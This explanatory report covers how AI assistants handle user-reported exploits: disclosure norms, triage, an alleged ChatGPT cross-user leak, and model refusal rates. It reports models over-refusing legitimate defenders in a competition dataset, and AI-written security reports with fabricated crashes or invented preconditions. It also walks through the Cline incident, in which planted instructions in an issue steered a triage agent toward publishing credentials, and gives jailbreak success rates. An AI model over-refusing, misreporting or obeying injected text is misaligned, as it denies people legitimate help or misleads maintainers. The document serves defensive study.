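# What an AI assistant should do with an exploit a user reports to it

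## Background: who is involved when a user reports an exploit to an assistant

AI assistants are programs that use large language models to converse with users and sometimes act on their behalf. Some, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are general-purpose, while others have a narrower role, such as the support chatbot on a shop's website. Users sometimes tell these assistants about security problems. For example, a programmer investigating a crash may realize that an attacker could cause it deliberately, or a customer may notice that a website shows information it shouldn't. The information in the conversation could then be used to fix the problem or to exploit it.

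Security researchers have argued for decades over what to do with exploits. The usual practice now is *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder privately reports the problem to whoever can fix it, then publishes after a fix or a deadline. This assumes the finder is a person who can contact that party and keep the problem secret in the meantime. An assistant often cannot contact anyone, and it talks with many people, any of whom might later ask about the same problem.

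This report refers to four parties. The *reporter* is the user who tells the assistant about the exploit. The *vendor* is whoever can fix the affected software, whether a large company or a couple of volunteers. The *developer* trains the model behind the assistant, and the *operator* deploys the assistant in its own product. One organisation can have several of these roles. For example, OpenAI is both developer and operator when somebody uses ChatGPT on OpenAI's own site.

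### Flaws, vulnerabilities and exploits

*The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* (CVD is short for coordinated vulnerability disclosure) defines a *vulnerability* as a condition or behaviour that lets someone violate an explicit or implicit security policy. This widely used definition comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988. Few shops publish a rule that customers may not read each other's orders, but the policy is implicit, so a website that lets them do so has a vulnerability.

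*Flaw* is a wider term. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common system for reporting problems with AI. It defines a flaw as any condition that allows a breach of a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, with or without an attacker. For example, an assistant that gives dangerous medical advice has a flaw even if nobody has attacked it.

CERT/CC defines an *exploit* as software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect, sometimes only to demonstrate that the vulnerability exists. Here the word also covers methods that need no software, since a sentence of instructions is enough to abuse some vulnerabilities. A *reproducer*, which security researchers usually call a proof of concept, is the code or set of steps that shows a vulnerability is real.

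Much of the difficulty comes from the overlap between these last two. A vendor may never find the problem without a reproducer, but the same twenty lines of code may be nearly all an attacker needs. CERT/CC's *Embargo Management Process Model* states that "exploits are information about vulnerabilities too", so a promise to keep a vulnerability private also covers the exploit.

### Three example reports

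In Report A, a user of a general-purpose assistant has found a memory error in an open-source library, a package of code that anyone may read and build into other programs. In a typical error of this kind, the library copies input into a block of memory without checking that it fits, and the excess overwrites whatever is next to the block. Often the program just crashes, but sometimes an attacker can choose the excess so that the program runs the attacker's instructions. The user has an input that causes a crash and wants to know what the crash means.

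**Report B.** A customer tells a shop's chatbot that changing the order number in a link brings up other people's orders. The website looks up the order number in the link without checking that the order belongs to the person requesting it. The exploit can be described in one sentence, and anyone who can edit a web address can use it without writing code.

In **Report C**, a user says that the assistant has just shown text that seems to come from a stranger's file. This may be a *cross-user leak*, in which information from one user's conversation reaches another user who has no right to it. The assistant may also have made the text up, since language models can invent a convincing letter or medical record. If the text is real, sending someone a copy as proof exposes the stranger's file to another person.

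The reports differ in what a fix involves. CERT/CC distinguishes a vulnerable product from a vulnerable instance, which is a single installation of it. Report A concerns a product, a library that its maintainers can fix, but the fix protects nobody until other projects adopt it and people install the update. Report B concerns one website, which the shop can repair in place, and CERT/CC notes that such repairs often lead to no public announcement. For report C, nobody can say what the fix would be until someone finds out where the text came from.

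### Why reporters tell the vendor first

Private reporting is the older practice, and for a long time it worked badly. In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a "Damned Good Idea"* (2007), the security writer Bruce Schneier recounts how researchers used to send details to software companies, which ignored them and sometimes threatened legal action. Researchers then announced that a vulnerability existed but withheld the details, and companies called the problem theoretical. Companies began to issue fixes only once researchers published everything. Schneier's explanation is that a vulnerability harms a product's users far more than the company that made it, so the company had little financial reason to fix it until publication brought bad press.

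Publishing everything became known as *full disclosure*, and the best-known place to do it was Bugtraq, a mailing list started in 1993. In *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*, Rauch (1999) added an argument for it that applies even when vendors are diligent. Quiet reporting relies on the honest reporter having found the vulnerability first, and Rauch thought this was often not the case, since attackers could hold an exploit for months or years before the vendor heard of it. When a second party independently finds the same vulnerability, it is called *rediscovery*. Where rediscovery is likely, secrecy mostly keeps the information from people who could have used it to defend themselves. Rauch did concede that full disclosure gives dangerous code to some people who will misuse it.

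Vendors gave that last point more weight. Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) cited ten years of experience for the view that exploitation becomes significantly more likely once details are public. Both sides were arguing from experience and from their own position. Rauch had helped found the company that maintained Bugtraq, and Microsoft had to pay for the hurried patches.

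The compromise was to notify the vendor first and publish later. Both sides conceded less than the quarrel suggests, since by Rauch's account Bugtraq already encouraged people to notify vendors before posting. Schneier accepted it too, provided that publication remained a real threat. It was first called "responsible disclosure", but the two sides disagreed about what was irresponsible, with vendors objecting to publication without a patch and researchers to vendors' failure to write one. Microsoft proposed "coordinated" instead, and CERT/CC and many others now prefer that word.

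Keeping quiet is therefore only half of the practice for an assistant. If the report stays in the chat, the vendor doesn't know about the exploit and has no reason to fix it quickly.

In coordinated disclosure, an *embargo* is the agreed period in which the details stay private. CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles* treat it as an informal agreement among the parties to a case, with no legal force, which anyone may decline or leave. Sharing the details with another party does not count as publication if that party accepts the terms. Embargoes fail more often as they grow longer and include more people, so CERT/CC advises including only those needed to deal with the report. A reporter who pastes embargoed details into a chat has arguably added another place where they are held, without asking the other parties.

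A *coordinator* is a neutral body, such as CERT/CC, that passes reports between reporters and vendors. Reporters turn to a coordinator when a vendor does not answer, when the two sides disagree, or when a vulnerability affects many vendors' products. A *bug bounty* is a programme that pays for reports. OpenSSF's *Guidance for Security Researchers to Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures*, written for people who find vulnerabilities in open-source software, contrasts bug bounties with vulnerability disclosure programmes, which offer a channel for reports but usually no money. Some bounty programmes include confidentiality terms, and a reporter who has accepted them may be less free to discuss the vulnerability with anyone, including an assistant, than a reporter under an ordinary embargo.

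### What an assistant keeps and what it can send

A report typed into a chat can persist in several places. During the conversation, the application sends the model the earlier messages along with each new one, so a reply can refer to a detail from an hour before. This does not change the model itself, so another user who opens a chat at the same moment gets a model with no trace of the report, unless there has been a failure like the one report C alleges.

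Many assistants also have a memory that outlasts the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on a user's past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps in later answers. OpenAI stores saved memories separately from chats, so deleting a conversation about a vulnerability may not delete a saved memory of it.

The developer also stores the conversation. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a chat that a user deletes from their history remains in the company's back-end storage for a time. Anthropic keeps a chat longer if automated systems flag it as violating the usage policy, and it separately retains the data that accompany a user's feedback. A conversation full of exploit code seems like something those systems might flag, in which case some of the most sensitive reports would be among those kept longest. An operator such as the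 shop may also keep transcripts. Depending on the user's settings and account type, the developer may train later models on the conversation, and those models could in principle repeat the reporter's words to other users.

None of this storage counts as reporting. The library's maintainers do not find out about the exploit from a copy of report A in a developer's logs, and possibly no one at the developer will ever read that copy.

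Whether an assistant can pass on a report depends on its tools, which are the operations that the surrounding software makes available to the model. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The application gives the model a list of tools along with the user's message. If a tool seems useful, the model produces a structured request that names it and fills in the details, such as the recipient and text of an email. The application's code carries out the request and returns the result, and the model then writes its reply. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop, and its examples include looking up account details and refunding a lost order.

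A shop might well give its chatbot only those two tools. The chatbot in report B could then refund the customer's order but could not open a ticket with the people who maintain the website. Many assistants have no tools for sending messages at all, so a report leaves the conversation only if the reporter passes it on. Handing a report to a person or team able to act on it is called *escalation*. An assistant can write "I have escalated this" even if it has no way to do so.

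### Five audiences, five answers

CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) begins by observing that the discovery of a vulnerability divides the world into people who know about it and people who don't. Those who know repeatedly face the questions of what to do about it and "Who else needs to know what, and when?" An answer to the second question must specify a person, the information they need and a time. The question "Should the assistant disclose this or withhold it?" has no good answer until someone specifies all three.

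At OpenStack, an open-source project for running cloud services, who knows about a vulnerability can change over the course of a single case. Under OpenStack's *Vulnerability Management* process, most reports are at first visible only to the reporter and the project's vulnerability team. If the problem is severe enough to justify an embargo, the team may bring in specialists who know the code. It later warns a vetted group of distributors and service providers, and the public learns of the problem when the fix is released. When secrecy would do more harm than good, OpenStack works in the open from the start.

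An assistant has five audiences to consider. The table shows who they are in the three reports.

| Audience | Report A: the library | Report B: the shop | Report C: the stranger's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter | The user who found the memory error | The customer | The user who saw the text |
| Vendor | The library's maintainers | The shop, or the firm that built its website | The developer or the operator, depending on the cause |
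| Operator | Whoever deploys the assistant; no part in the flaw | The shop | Whoever deploys the assistant; possibly the source |
| Developer | The company behind the model; no part in the flaw | The company behind the chatbot's model; no part in the flaw | The company behind the model; possibly the source |
| Other users and the public | Everyone who runs software containing the library, and anyone who might attack it | The other customers, and anyone who might read their orders | The stranger, and others whose files might appear |

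The reporter already has the information, so an assistant protects nobody by refusing to discuss what the reporter has just typed. But it could do harm by adding to that information. In report A, the user has a crash, and the assistant would be adding something new if it wrote a program that uses the crash to take over a computer. In report C, the reporter has seen part of a file and has no right to see the rest.

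The vendor needs the most information about the exploit. Withholding the reproducer from the library's maintainers slows the repair without hindering attackers. The same is true of the shop in report B, which is both vendor and operator. In report A, the operator might be an accountancy firm that has put an assistant on its staff website. The firm has no part in repairing the library, so sending it the exploit would spread the details to more people for no benefit, although it may need to install the update later if its own systems use the library.

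The developer is not directly involved in reports A and B, even if its servers hold a copy of both. In report C it may be the only party able to find out what happened, but a message in the chat is still a poor way to reach it. OpenAI, for example, directs people who find vulnerabilities in its systems to its bug bounty programme. A reporter also cannot count on the developer to tell everyone else who needs to know, because Longpre and colleagues found that organisations receiving reports of AI flaws rarely share them with other affected parties.

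Other users and the public are the hardest audience because they include both the people at risk and the people who would attack them, and an assistant usually cannot tell which is which. Before a fix exists, the details of report A would mostly help attackers. Once the maintainers release one, everyone who runs the library needs to know that an update is available and why it matters. The shop may need to tell its other customers that strangers could read their orders, but it can do so without explaining how to alter the link.

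## Sorting the report: what is affected, whether it is real and how urgent it is

Before anyone can decide who needs to know about an exploit, someone has to work out what the report concerns, whether it is true and how urgent it is. Security teams call this *triage*. The vendor will do its own triage later, so the assistant rarely has the last word, but its judgement affects whether the vendor gets a usable report. An assistant can work through five questions:

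1. Which system has the problem?
2. Which trust boundary does the problem cross? In other words, who can do or see something that the system should have prevented?
3. What evidence is there?
4. Is anyone already using the exploit?
5. Is the problem already public?

Following this order saves work because testing a reproducer against the wrong program is pointless. The exception is when a reporter describes an attack in progress. For example, if a customer says a stranger has just changed their delivery address, the vendor needs to know immediately, and the other questions can be answered later.

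### The affected system and the boundary

Reporters can easily blame the wrong system. In report A the crash happens inside the library, but the mistake could be in the user's own program, for example if it overstates the size of a block of memory it passes to the library. The library's maintainers couldn't fix that. In report B the flaw that the customer reports to the chatbot is in the website. In report C the text may come from the reporter's own material, because some assistants draw on past chats and connected apps. A document that a colleague shared months ago can look like a stranger's file, so the assistant should ask about that first.

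The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has a written threat model that defines its trust boundaries. Ordinary users must be able to keep their files, memory and messages private from other ordinary users of the same machine, and users without special permissions must not be able to reconfigure the system or bring it down. A bug that breaks one of these guarantees is a vulnerability, while a bug that helps only someone who has already broken another guarantee is just a weakness. The kernel's developers also don't count actions that users already had permission to take, or attacks that work only in a laboratory or need billions of attempts, as vulnerabilities.

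For report A, the answer depends on who can supply the input. If the library reads pictures that a program downloads from the internet, a stranger can send one that crashes the program. If it reads only a settings file that the computer's owner writes, the owner can crash only their own program, which is a bug but not really an attack. Report B clearly crosses a boundary, since one customer can read another's orders. Report C crosses one only if the text is real, so the assistant has to answer the third question before the second.

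### The evidence, using the Linux kernel's list

In the Linux kernel's *Security bugs*, the developers require four things in every report:

- **Version.** The reporter must give an exact version or range. "Latest" is not acceptable because its meaning changes with time, and many reports concern bugs that the developers have already fixed.
- **Description.** This covers what happens, with traces that show it, and why the reporter considers it a problem in the kernel.
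- **Reproducer.** The developers need a way to trigger the problem and a way to confirm that it happened. They accept source code, scripts or instructions, but not a program in binary form only.
- **Conditions.** The reporter must mention any settings, permissions or timing that the problem depends on.

The same rules require an AI assistant helping with a kernel report to include all four. The list also works as an intake form for other reports, though it needs some changes for websites and assistants.

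| Item | Report A: the library | Report B: the shop | Report C: the stranger's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | The exact release, and whether the newest one also crashes | The page's address and the time, since customers usually cannot see a website's version | The time, the product and model, and the conversation's identifier if the user can see one |
| Description | The crash trace, and how an outsider could supply the input | Changing the order number brings up other people's orders | The kind of text, such as "a medical letter", without names or contents |
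| Reproducer | The input and the command that loads it | The steps, without any further orders opened to prove the point | Probably none; what the user did just before the text appeared |
| Conditions | Operating system and build settings | Whether the customer was logged in | Which files, connected apps and memory features were in use |

The user in report A can probably fill in everything with an hour's work, and the most useful thing the assistant can ask them to do is try the newest release. The customer in report B has already given nearly everything the shop needs. Opening two hundred more orders would expose two hundred more people without making the report more convincing.

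Report C does not fit the form. If a stranger's medical letter appeared on someone's screen, the harm has already happened, even if it never happens again. The kernel's developers reason that if nobody can reproduce an issue, nobody can exploit it, and "thus it is not a security bug". That is sensible for a kernel, where an attacker has to be able to trigger the bug, but it does not apply to Report C.

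When an item is missing, the assistant should say so. A language model can easily make up a plausible version number or crash trace to fill the gap, and maintainers have already seen many such fabrications.

### How AI-written reports go wrong

In a talk called *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Daniel Stenberg examined one such report. Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data transfer program with billions of installations. The supposedly vulnerable function did not exist, and the report included a made-up crash and a made-up session in a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. curl received so many worthless reports that it ended its bug bounty at the start of 2026. Before that, according to LWN, Stenberg tried a form that required reporters to declare any use of AI, but people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports.

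Completely fabricated reports have since become much less common, at least at curl. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April junk reports had stopped being a problem, even though almost every report involved AI. About 15 or 16% of reports described confirmed vulnerabilities, a rate at least as high as in 2024. An assistant therefore learns little about whether a report is true from signs that AI helped write it.

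The more common fault now is mistaking a real but ordinary bug for a vulnerability. In November 2026 Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that examines open-source projects, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), the curl team confirmed five and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, which probably lowered the number confirmed. Still, 41 of the 45 findings were real bugs, so the scanner was much better at finding bugs than at judging whether they affected security.

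Invented preconditions explain many of these misjudgements. *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, by the developer defnull, describes several reports that assume the attacker has already broken in. In one, an attacker could run code on a server if the secret key that protects its cookies leaked. In another, the reporter claimed that malformed text could crash a program, but demonstrated it by calling an internal function directly, which bypassed the usual safeguards. Such a reproducer can run without showing that an attacker could reach the bug. defnull makes an exception for bugs that make another common bug drastically worse, which deserve a fix, though a public bug report is usually enough.

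Reports can also exaggerate an exploit's impact. The kernel's developers complain that AI-written reports invent theoretical consequences, and they ask for verifiable facts, such as which permission an attacker gains. In *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026), Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson argue that outsiders can't rate an organisation's risk because they don't know how it has set up the software or what other protections it has. An assistant is in the same position, so it can explain what the exploit lets someone do but should be wary of calling the result "critical".

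If an assistant mistakenly tells a user that their crash is a serious vulnerability, the user will quite reasonably report it, and a developer will have to spend time reviewing it. Aniszczyk and colleagues estimate that one report takes a developer between one and eight hours to review. In *Needle problem?* (2026), the security researcher Casey Ellis writes that AI has made reports almost free to send, and that good and bad reports have both increased tenfold.

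### Checks to make before endorsing a claim

If the source code is available, the assistant can first check that the function exists in the version the reporter named. That check alone would have exposed the fabricated curl report. The assistant can then trace the input back from the crash to a place where an outsider could supply it. If the library rejects overlong input before it reaches the faulty line, the attack probably doesn't work.

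The next check is to run the reproducer against the current release in an isolated environment. The kernel's developers want reporters to test AI-generated reproducers thoroughly and to seriously doubt any report whose reproducer fails. An assistant that cannot run code should say that the reproducer is untested, even if the code looks right.

Finally, the assistant can check what an exploit gives an attacker beyond what they needed to use it. If an exploit requires the administrator's password and lets the attacker delete files, the attacker gains nothing, because an administrator can already delete files.

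The assistant should apply the same checks to its own suggestions. Suppose the user in report A pastes a crash, the assistant says it could be exploitable, and the user later writes, "I've found an exploitable bug." The user is repeating the assistant's guess and has added no new evidence.

The chatbot in report B cannot make most of these checks, and it shouldn't try the altered link itself, since that would open yet another customer's order. It doesn't need to, because the customer has given exact steps, the mistake is familiar, and the shop can test it in a minute with two of its own accounts. When a claim is plausible and easy for the vendor to check, passing it on as unverified is better than holding it back. The kernel's security team would similarly "rather triage a borderline report than miss a real vulnerability".

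The assistant's summary should separate observation from inference. For report A, the assistant might write that a particular input crashes a particular version, that the newest release crashes too, and that nobody has yet shown that an attacker can control what happens next. Maintainers can act on this summary, and it will still be accurate if the bug turns out to be harmless.

### A leak or a hallucination: the ChatGPT case on Bugcrowd

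In 2026 Adam Uzonyi, an independent security researcher, sent OpenAI a report much like report C through Bugcrowd, a platform that runs bug bounties for companies. By his account in *Cross-Tenant Context Isolation Failure in ChatGPT* (2026), he was using ChatGPT for ordinary tasks when it produced detailed information, including health information, that came from neither his account nor his uploads. He suspected that the system had failed to check who was allowed to see the data, which is also the mistake in report B.

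A reviewer closed the report as "Not reproducible", saying it contained too little information to replicate the finding, and asked for proof of impact. Uzonyi filed a second report insisting that the data were real, but the reviewers treated it as a duplicate. He then filed another, with a title that began "URGENT: CRITICAL DATA BREACH" and mentioned prompt injection, an attack that uses hidden or hostile instructions. He later wrote that the case had not involved prompt injection.

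The original report was then reopened. The reviewers explained that a broader internal review had validated the underlying technical issue, which had "occurred only in narrow conditions". The report was rated P1, the rating for critical problems, and received a $2,000 reward. OpenAI said it had fixed the issue. Uzonyi points out that the evidence had not changed since the first reviewer rejected it; the difference was that the later review was more thorough.

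Uzonyi's write-up contradicts itself on whether the data were real. According to the abstract, OpenAI later confirmed that the output was authentic data belonging to another user. According to a later passage, OpenAI did not confirm this, or that the output contained personal or health information. The later passage fits better with OpenAI's acknowledgement, which, as quoted in the write-up, refers only to output that "appeared to contain potentially sensitive information". The reward and the rating show that OpenAI found a serious fault, but not that a real patient's records appeared on Uzonyi's screen. Uzonyi also writes that OpenAI's validation of the issue depended on a check of internal logs, but later calls this an unconfirmed inference.

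His main recommendation still holds. Someone with access to the company's internal records should check reports of this kind before anyone closes them as not reproducible. Repeating the prompt shows only whether the fault happens again, and reading the text doesn't show whether it was leaked, because invented text can be just as detailed. Even if the text names a real person, the model may have learned the name in training, and searching for it online spreads that person's details further. To tell a leak from a hallucination, someone has to check whether the text matches another user's data and whether the system brought that data into this conversation, and only the developer or operator has the records to do that.

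Uzonyi would treat specific, consistent personal details as a reason to make the check. That seems right, as long as nobody treats them as proof. Requiring someone to reproduce the problem makes more sense for other flaws. For example, OpenAI accepts reports of attackers hijacking its agents only if the attack works at least half the time. A leak that needs an unusual coincidence on the company's servers would almost never meet that standard.

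In report C, the assistant should tell the user that it cannot determine whether the text is real. It would be guessing if it reassured the user with "I made that up" or alarmed them with "that is somebody's file". It should also decline to continue or repeat the text, in case it is real.

### Attacks under way and flaws already public

Reporters sometimes have direct signs of an attack, such as strange requests in a server's log or an exploit that other people are already passing around, but most have no way of knowing whether attacks are happening. If a reporter hasn't seen any, the assistant should record "the reporter has seen no attacks" rather than "there are no attacks", which is a much stronger claim.

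Without such signs, urgency depends mainly on how easy the exploit is and how many people it threatens. The kernel's developers reserve their private security list for bugs that are easy to exploit and put many users in imminent danger. By that standard, report B is the most urgent of the three, because anyone can edit a link and every customer's orders are exposed. Report A can wait a little while the user finds out whether the crash is also a security flaw. Report C's urgency is hard to judge. It may be nothing, but a real leak could still be affecting other people, so the developer should check the records quickly.

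Most reports to a mature project are not emergencies. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg writes that curl's security team could quickly rate over 90% of recent years' submissions below high severity. An assistant that called most curl reports critical would nearly always be wrong. The figure is weak evidence about shops' websites, where a one-line exploit may expose every customer. According to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), curl's team agrees on a severity with the reporter only after asking follow-up questions and testing the reproducer.

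The assistant also needs to check whether the flaw is already public, and it cannot rely on memory. Aniszczyk and colleagues describe models as "frozen in time", because training gives them no knowledge of later events. An assistant with a search tool can consult the project's own list of vulnerabilities, such as the one on curl's website. It should search for the library's name and version and keep the reproducer out of the query.

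If the flaw is on the list and a fix exists, the user needs the update, and there is no need to report the flaw to the maintainers again. If an exploit is public but there is no fix, the case is more urgent. Finding no match is only weak evidence that the flaw is new, because someone else may have reported it privately the day before. The kernel's developers treat any bug found with AI as already public, which mostly affects how long to keep the details private.

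### Reports that carry hostile instructions

A report is also untrusted input. Someone can write one to manipulate the AI system that reads it, for example by including an instruction to run a command or approve a payment. A language model receives the report together with its operator's instructions, and it may follow the instructions in the report instead. This is *prompt injection*, which Uzonyi's title mentioned by mistake.

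Cline, a company that makes an AI coding tool, set up an AI agent in December 2025 to sort the issues that people filed on its public project page. Anyone could file an issue, and the agent could run commands on its machine. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), an issue containing hostile instructions could therefore start a chain of steps leading to the credentials that Cline used to publish its software. The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the danger privately on 1 January 2026. Cline did not act until he made it public on 9 February, when it removed the agent within half an hour. But Cline failed to cancel one of the exposed credentials, and eight days later somebody used that credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program.

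That version was available for about eight hours and installed a harmless program that users had not asked for. Cline found no sign that anyone had taken user data. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) attributes the release to an unknown actor who reportedly used the route through the triage agent.

Cline concluded that its arrangement had been "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning that anyone with a GitHub account could have run commands on the machine. The company decided that any similar automation in future would be read-only and unable to run commands. An agent restricted in this way cannot test a reproducer. A team that also wants to test reproducers can run them on a separate, disposable machine that holds no passwords and has no connection to the systems that publish its software.

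The danger is smaller in an ordinary chat, where the reporter is the user and the assistant may have no tools. But users also paste in emails and logs that other people wrote. The shop's chatbot can issue refunds, so someone could write in a supposed security report that the only way to confirm the flaw is to refund a particular order. The chatbot can pass that claim to the shop's staff with the rest of the report, but it should issue a refund only under the shop's rules.

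## Helping the person who reported it: how much exploit detail to work through

An assistant can safely summarise or translate details that the reporter already has. According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, OpenAI's published rules for its models treat hazardous information as restricted content, which a model may still transform when the user has supplied it.

The risk comes from what the assistant adds to what the user already has. Suppose someone pastes one line from a library's changelog, "fixed overflow in colour table", and asks for an image that triggers the bug. They may say they found the bug themselves, but the assistant would be giving them a trigger they didn't have.

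### Six kinds of help, from least to most added risk

| Help | What the assistant adds in report A | What an attacker would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the impact | What a memory error of this kind can lead to | Little beyond a textbook |
| Drafting the report | Order and clear wording | A readable account of the bug, if the report leaks |
| Writing a patch | The missing check | The exact place of the mistake, if they didn't know it |
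| Confirming the flaw | A test on the newest release, and the path from outside input to the crash | Certainty that the bug is real and still there |
| Building a minimal reproducer | A file cut down to the bytes that matter | A tidy way to crash the program |
| Building a reliable attack, or finding victims | Code that takes over a computer, or a list of vulnerable machines | Nearly everything they need |

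The last step, turning a crash into a takeover, is by far the largest. An attacker has to make the excess data overwrite something useful, such as the address of the instruction the program will run next. Modern operating systems place a program's memory at unpredictable addresses, so the attacker also has to find out where things are. The attack then has to work on computers other than the one where the crash first happened. The library's maintainers need none of this to add a missing length check, so an assistant can decline the last step and still give an honest reporter nearly all the help they need.

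The middle of the ranking is less clear. Crashing a server that thousands of people use is an attack in itself, so for some software a minimal reproducer is already dangerous. A patch is safer to hand over. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer a model directly, and that the risk is much lower if users can receive only specific outputs, such as a patch.

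In report B the customer already has a complete and reliable exploit. The assistant could still help use it on a larger scale, for example by writing a script that opens every order number in turn or by searching for other shops that run the same software. It should do neither, but it can help the customer describe the problem.

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose a more formal version of this judgement in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*. They rate a request on how much it contributes to an attack, how much harm the attack could do, how technically complex the work is, how much it helps defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for it. They base these ratings on the request's technical substance, not the user's stated intent. A patch for report A does well by these measures because it helps defenders a great deal and contributes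 little to an attack. A working takeover does badly, even if the user is honest about why they want it.

### How much a current model can add

According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits. The user in report A might ask for something very similar. Whether models accept such requests therefore matters more than it would if they were bad at building attacks.

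Models can also attack whole networks without help. In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had strong security controls and no planted way in. The models started with a network connection but no login, and had to obtain an administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

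AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so a member of the public would not get the same help. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other limits of the test. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which is closer to the situation in report A. Still, a reporter's lack of skill or money is no longer a good guide to what they could do with an assistant that agreed to everything.

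### The arguments for and against refusing

The case for refusing is that an assistant cannot verify a user's intent, and cannot take back an attack once it has written one. Someone who wants an attack can easily paste a crash and say they plan to tell the maintainers. Even an honest reporter could later lose control of the code or change their mind.

Users try many other ways of talking a model into helping. OpenAI tests its models on a set of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's rules. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of these requests for disallowed cyber help, while GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, so about one in twelve still succeeded.

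The case against refusing is that honest people ask for the same things as attackers, in the same words. Attackers can switch to a model without safeguards, while an employee may be allowed to use only the assistant their company has approved. If the assistant turns away the user in report A, the user might send the maintainers a worse report or none at all. It is hard to say how often that happens, because unreported flaws leave no record.

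Each argument is right about different rows of the table. Refusing to explain a crash or draft a report protects almost nobody and could keep a useful warning from the maintainers. A working takeover would help an attacker a lot, and the maintainers lose very little if the assistant refuses to build one. Confirming the flaw and building a reproducer are the hard cases, because maintainers want both and attackers can use them too.

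### How often models refuse defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals using 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. Every request came from a defender with permission to do the work, so every refusal was a mistake. The paper tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, all from 2024.

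The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The rate also depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Hardening a system against attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Reading logs | 0% |

Report A is closest to assessing vulnerabilities. In these figures, Campbell and colleagues counted flat refusals as well as replies that deflected the question or gave only generic advice. They identified all of these by searching for typical phrases, which may have misclassified some replies.

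Models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. The paper describes the two groups as equivalent in meaning, but the percentages are consistent with a simple split of the whole dataset, so the requests may have differed in other ways too. The models also seem to have done more than match words. Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict refusals, and one that used the overall meaning of a request scored 0.827, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used only attack words and claims of permission scored 0.572.

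Surprisingly, students who claimed permission, for example by saying "I'm on the blue team" (the defenders), were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for students who didn't. The claims themselves probably increased refusals, because the rate fell to 13.7% when Campbell and colleagues removed them and kept the tasks the same. The difference is therefore unlikely to be only a result of students mentioning permission mainly when asking for something sensitive. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models learned to distrust such claims because attackers often fake them. The paper gives a refusal rate of 50% for requests with both attack words and a claim of permission, but its other percentages imply that this group contained only about ten conversations.

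These numbers shouldn't be read as refusal rates for the models of late 2026, but many defenders were still meeting high refusal rates across the leading models in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). For example, AppSec Santa (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, blocked a practitioner's questions about a worm that targets Claude Code.

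An assistant should give a claim such as "I'm a security researcher" little weight in either direction. If the help is safe enough to give to anyone who pastes this crash, the assistant doesn't need to know whether the user is honest.

### Behaviour rules and classifiers

Developers handle the conflict in several layers, beginning with general rules for the model. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) aims to maximise users' freedom and minimise harm, and acknowledges that model behaviour alone cannot deal with every risk. OpenAI also prohibits cyber abuse, which includes otherwise legitimate security work done with malicious intent or without permission. It has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, so two people who paste the same crash may get different answers.

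The next layer is a *classifier*, a separate system that scans requests and can block them even if the model would have answered. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, a help article since replaced, described two blocked categories. One was work with almost no defensive use, such as writing ransomware. The other was *dual-use* work, such as exploiting a vulnerability, which helps both attackers and defenders. Anthropic would lift only the second kind of block, and only for users it had verified.

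As of October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* states that any user can ask the company's generally available models to review code for security, patch known issues, sort security alerts and find vulnerabilities in the user's own source code. Anthropic's classifiers may interrupt malware analysis and exploit validation.

This puts the line in the middle of the ranking. Explaining, drafting and patching are mostly permitted, but running a reproducer to confirm a flaw could look like exploit validation. If a classifier blocks that check, the assistant should say which step it couldn't complete and continue with the others. The user can run the reproducer themselves and paste the result.

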